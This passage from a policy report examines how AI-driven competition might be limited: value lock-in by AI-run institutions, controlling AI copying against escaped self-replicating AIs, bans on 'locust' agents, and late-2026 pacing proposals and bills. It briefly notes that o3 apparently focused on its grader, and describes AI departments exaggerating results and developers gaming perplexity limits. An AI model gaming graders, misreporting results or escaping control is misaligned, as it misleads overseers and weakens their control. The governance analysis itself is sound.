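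Hanson would consider Alexander's gamble if every alternative led to almost nothing of value. Suppose the ideal ruler would bring about a future worth 100, and an attempt to build it has a 20 per cent chance of working and otherwise leaves nothing. The attempt is worth 20 on average, so it is worth making if competition would leave a future worth 1, but not if it would leave one worth 50. Alexander and Hanson could therefore agree about how dangerous the attempt is and still disagree about whether to make it, because they expect different outcomes from competition.

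Carlsmith takes a position between them, and thinks the best futures would need a lot of constraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. But Carlsmith also finds the idea frightening, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government that suppressed anything capable of outgrowing it would be acting much like Cronus. People who favour more control tend to picture the version they would choose, but they may get a totalitarian or merely incompetent one, in which established powers keep newcomers out and experimentation stops.

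A member of Carlsmith's audience said this sounded like the targeted limits that liberal democracies already put on capitalism. Carlsmith more or less agreed, and said that the true answer is sometimes boring. The approach might still be hard to carry out. Democracies find the right limits by trial and error and by watching one another, but a limit on creatures that spread at nearly the speed of light may have to work the first time.

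### Could a ruler's values last?

A limit on competition does little good if it holds for a century and unlimited competition follows for a billion years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that limits could last much longer. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think people could use it to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

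Human institutions change partly because their members die and the replacements want different things. An institution run by AIs could store an entire mind that understood the founders' wishes, keep copies in many places and correct any errors in the copies. When a hard case came up, it could start a fresh copy that had not drifted, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask it what to do.

It could also consult several copies and take a vote, as a computer can with copies of a file. Voting doesn't help if the same experience misleads all the copies, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing them differently.

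The institution would also have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. The institution could then run enough loyal AIs to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their best guess is that it could stay dominant until it met powerful aliens or ran out of usable resources.

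To have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, though, an institution would have to keep its risk of failure below about 1 in 14,000 per century. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its own earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues argue in much more detail, but only that lasting institutions are feasible. They say little about whether anybody would want to build one.

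These methods would preserve cruel or foolish values as faithfully as good ones. The safeguards could also do damage. A cautious institution might forbid philosophy if new ideas could change its AIs' goals, or might even halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues regard badly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk. They also point out that liberal democracy may need some of the same stability to survive.

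The world's values might stabilize even without a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen if technology had stopped changing, people no longer died, anybody could easily give an AI lasting goals, and AIs were equally good at gaining power whatever they wanted. That last condition is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, and locusts would violate it. So if locusts are a real danger, values may not stabilize on their own in a world of several powers.

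### Competition inside a ruler

Cells joined to form animals, and people formed tribes and then states. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, asks whether this process will end in a world government, but notes that people in a state, unlike an animal's cells, compete for money, office and status, and that this competition shapes what the state does. If a singleton were made up of many AIs, competition among them could likewise have a large effect on what it does, even if it had one official goal.

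Suppose a single ruler has 1,000 departments and gives more computing power each year to those that report the best results. Departments that exaggerate will then gain computing power that would have gone to honest ones. The ruler can appoint auditors, but the auditors are another department, with their own reasons to report success. The ruler could abolish internal contests, but then it could not easily tell which departments were failing, and would be open to the decay that Hanson fears.

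Values may also drift as the singleton expands. Checking that a successor wants the same things takes time, so agents that check less carefully can multiply faster. Some European countries lost control of their colonies but still had an enormous influence on the world through them. But an agent whose successors had nothing in common with it would not have spread its values at all. Competition might therefore favour fairly loyal successors over perfectly loyal ones, which would be enough to keep values changing.

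Distance makes it harder for a single ruler to keep control. An order from Earth would take 50,000 years to reach a settlement 50,000 light-years away, and it would take another 50,000 years to hear whether the settlers had obeyed. If nobody can reliably keep values from changing, a large enough singleton will eventually break up into competitors.

Even if competition never ended, early choices could still matter. Agents would mostly have to adapt to one another, so many different arrangements may be stable, and which one comes about may depend on the starting conditions. Living things have competed for billions of years and still carry features inherited from distant ancestors. People might therefore influence the values of the far future without being able to make any of them permanent.

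Tomasik expects concern for the powerless to fade if harsh competition returns, and is more hopeful about a future without it. But ending competition wouldn't necessarily end suffering. A ruler with no rivals might run simulations of wild nature, including its misery. And if pain is important for learning quickly, the ruler's AIs might suffer even though nothing threatened them.

### Controlling which AIs people copy

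Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned about evolvable AI, want people to keep central control of AI reproduction to guard against feral AIs. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think this control has to be "absolute and complete". AIs and people use some of the same resources, so the researchers expect an efficient self-copying system to eventually take what people need to survive.

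Complete control is a very high standard. If AIs are copied 10 million times a year and one copy in a million escapes, there will be ten escapes a year. Reducing that to one a century would require a failure rate of one in a billion. Even one in a million seems ambitious when anyone can download and copy open-weight models.

Control over copying also doesn't prevent several kinds of competition. A developer could still breed AIs that deceive their users, and the owners of obedient AIs could still give up, under competitive pressure, whatever doesn't help them win.

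A controller that decided which AIs anyone in the world could copy would have a say over most of the world's labour and eventually its armies, which would make it close to a singleton. If the United States and China each had a controller of their own, both could contain AIs that nobody controls while still developing obedient ones to defeat each other. Even this limited control would be worth having. Neither government gains from an uncontrolled AI, so the two could cooperate against escapes without trusting each other about much else.

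### Keeping locusts out

A ban on creating agents with locust-like values would deal with the problem that treaties can't, if it came before any powerful locusts existed. One of Carlsmith's listeners suggested that everyone else could then agree to live with a wide variety of values. Enforcing the ban wouldn't require a single ruler, because every power that wants to do something with its galaxies would lose out if locusts burned them. Carlsmith thought the suggestion would help if locusts were the only serious danger, but said that people still need to consider other ways good values could lose.

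Inspectors would have to examine an agent's internal workings to learn its goals, because a patient agent with good values can behave just like a locust until the race is over. Another listener pointed out that the first locusts will probably be only partly locust-like. A company that values growth a little more than its customers do is not a large-scale threat, and there is no obvious point at which a regulator should step in. Carlsmith answered that the same reasoning applies to every degree of locust-likeness, which is right but makes the necessary control much more intrusive.

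The ban also has to stop locust probes before they leave, because police travelling at the same speed would never catch them. Even if a probe left at 99 per cent of the speed of light and the police followed ten years later at 99.9 per cent, they would need 1,100 years to catch it. By then it could have sent out probes of its own from hundreds of stars.

Even a perfect ban could fail if a civilisation that had limited its own growth met an alien one that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts that people would then probably lose or get caught in an arms race, but guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be near enough to meet.

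### Treaties and shields

Enforceable agreements suit the opposite kind of problem, in which every power would like to stop wasting resources but none wants to stop alone. In the prisoner's dilemma near the beginning of this report, a player gains 2 units by cheating a cooperative partner. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a fine of more than 20 units makes cheating unprofitable. Such a fine can deter ordinary violations, such as running a few more data centres than the treaty allows. But if a violation would turn the violator into a singleton, nobody could collect the fine, so inspectors would have to discover the violation while the violator was still weak enough to stop.

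Technology that favours defence would reduce the need for both treaties and rulers, because powers that can't conquer one another have less to fear. Better security could also protect people from carelessly built AIs. Defensive technology would help prevent conquest and reduce some of the waste of arms races, but it wouldn't limit competition for customers or the race to claim empty space.

Strong defences also make every other limit harder to enforce. Suppose one unit of defence stops ten units of attack, and a power with 10 per cent of the world's resources starts building locusts. The rest of the world has only nine times as much, so it can't invade. The same defences would protect a power that tortured digital minds. People who hope that defence will win in space are therefore hoping for a world where nobody can stop what happens inside another power's borders. Other powers could only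 refuse to trade with it or threaten anything that left its territory.

### Slowing the laboratories in late 2026

The measures under discussion in December 2026 apply to the companies that develop AI. The most technical one would limit how well a model can predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about that prediction. A perplexity of 10 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. More capable models usually have lower perplexity.

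OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November, even though they help competitors see where it stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that concern. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

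Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, releasing Anthropic's equivalent figures and welcoming the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan warned that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. A perplexity limit would have treated them as the same because they were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

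Developers under such a limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which seems to have made o3 focus more on its grader. A limit on computing power would still let developers improve their algorithms, which Kaplan reports account for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter "z". Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and its developer removes every word containing a "z" from the training data. If such words make up 1 per cent of the test, and the model now gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance, its perplexity rises to about 11.2, so it looks weaker even though it is almost as useful. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better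 than nothing and could form part of a stricter set of rules.

A common limit would also let rivals catch up with the leader. If the leading company stops at the limit for six months, a rival six months behind draws level. By Millidge's reasoning, this makes a singleton less likely, but more companies would be close together when the limit was lifted.

Outsiders would need to check all this, and rivalry makes that harder. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.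 That may well be true, but the same concern will make a limit that depends on companies' openness hard to police.

### What the bills would restrain

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would place outside evaluators inside each company, set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and establish some control over the pace of the whole industry. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

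Three bills before the US Congress would write some of these ideas into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law by early December.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limit on the growth of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Yes, the regulator could set one |
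| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Not directly |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting competition itself. Under the bill, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could cap how fast companies increase their AIs' capabilities or the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. People would then continue to choose each new generation of AIs, as Boudry and Friederich's argument about domestication requires. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models did to outsiders, so careless companies would have to pay for some of the harm that other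 people now bear.

The bill's main weakness is delay. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would not start until mid-2028. At the speed METR found at Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did at the earlier pace. The bill also has only one Republican backer so far.

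On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors can catch a company that neglects its own rules, but they can't make it slow down when a rival is being reckless.

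American rules wouldn't bind China. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this and also wants to keep American limits on chip exports. Rivals with poor information sometimes end up fighting because one mistakes an accident for an attack. A hotline could prevent that, but it wouldn't let either side inspect the other's laboratories.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In every country that signed, a serious rule on oversight could restrain AIs that design their own successors. But the compact is only a proposal, and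 even a government that kept to it could keep building AIs to outcompete everyone else's, as long as people supervised the work.
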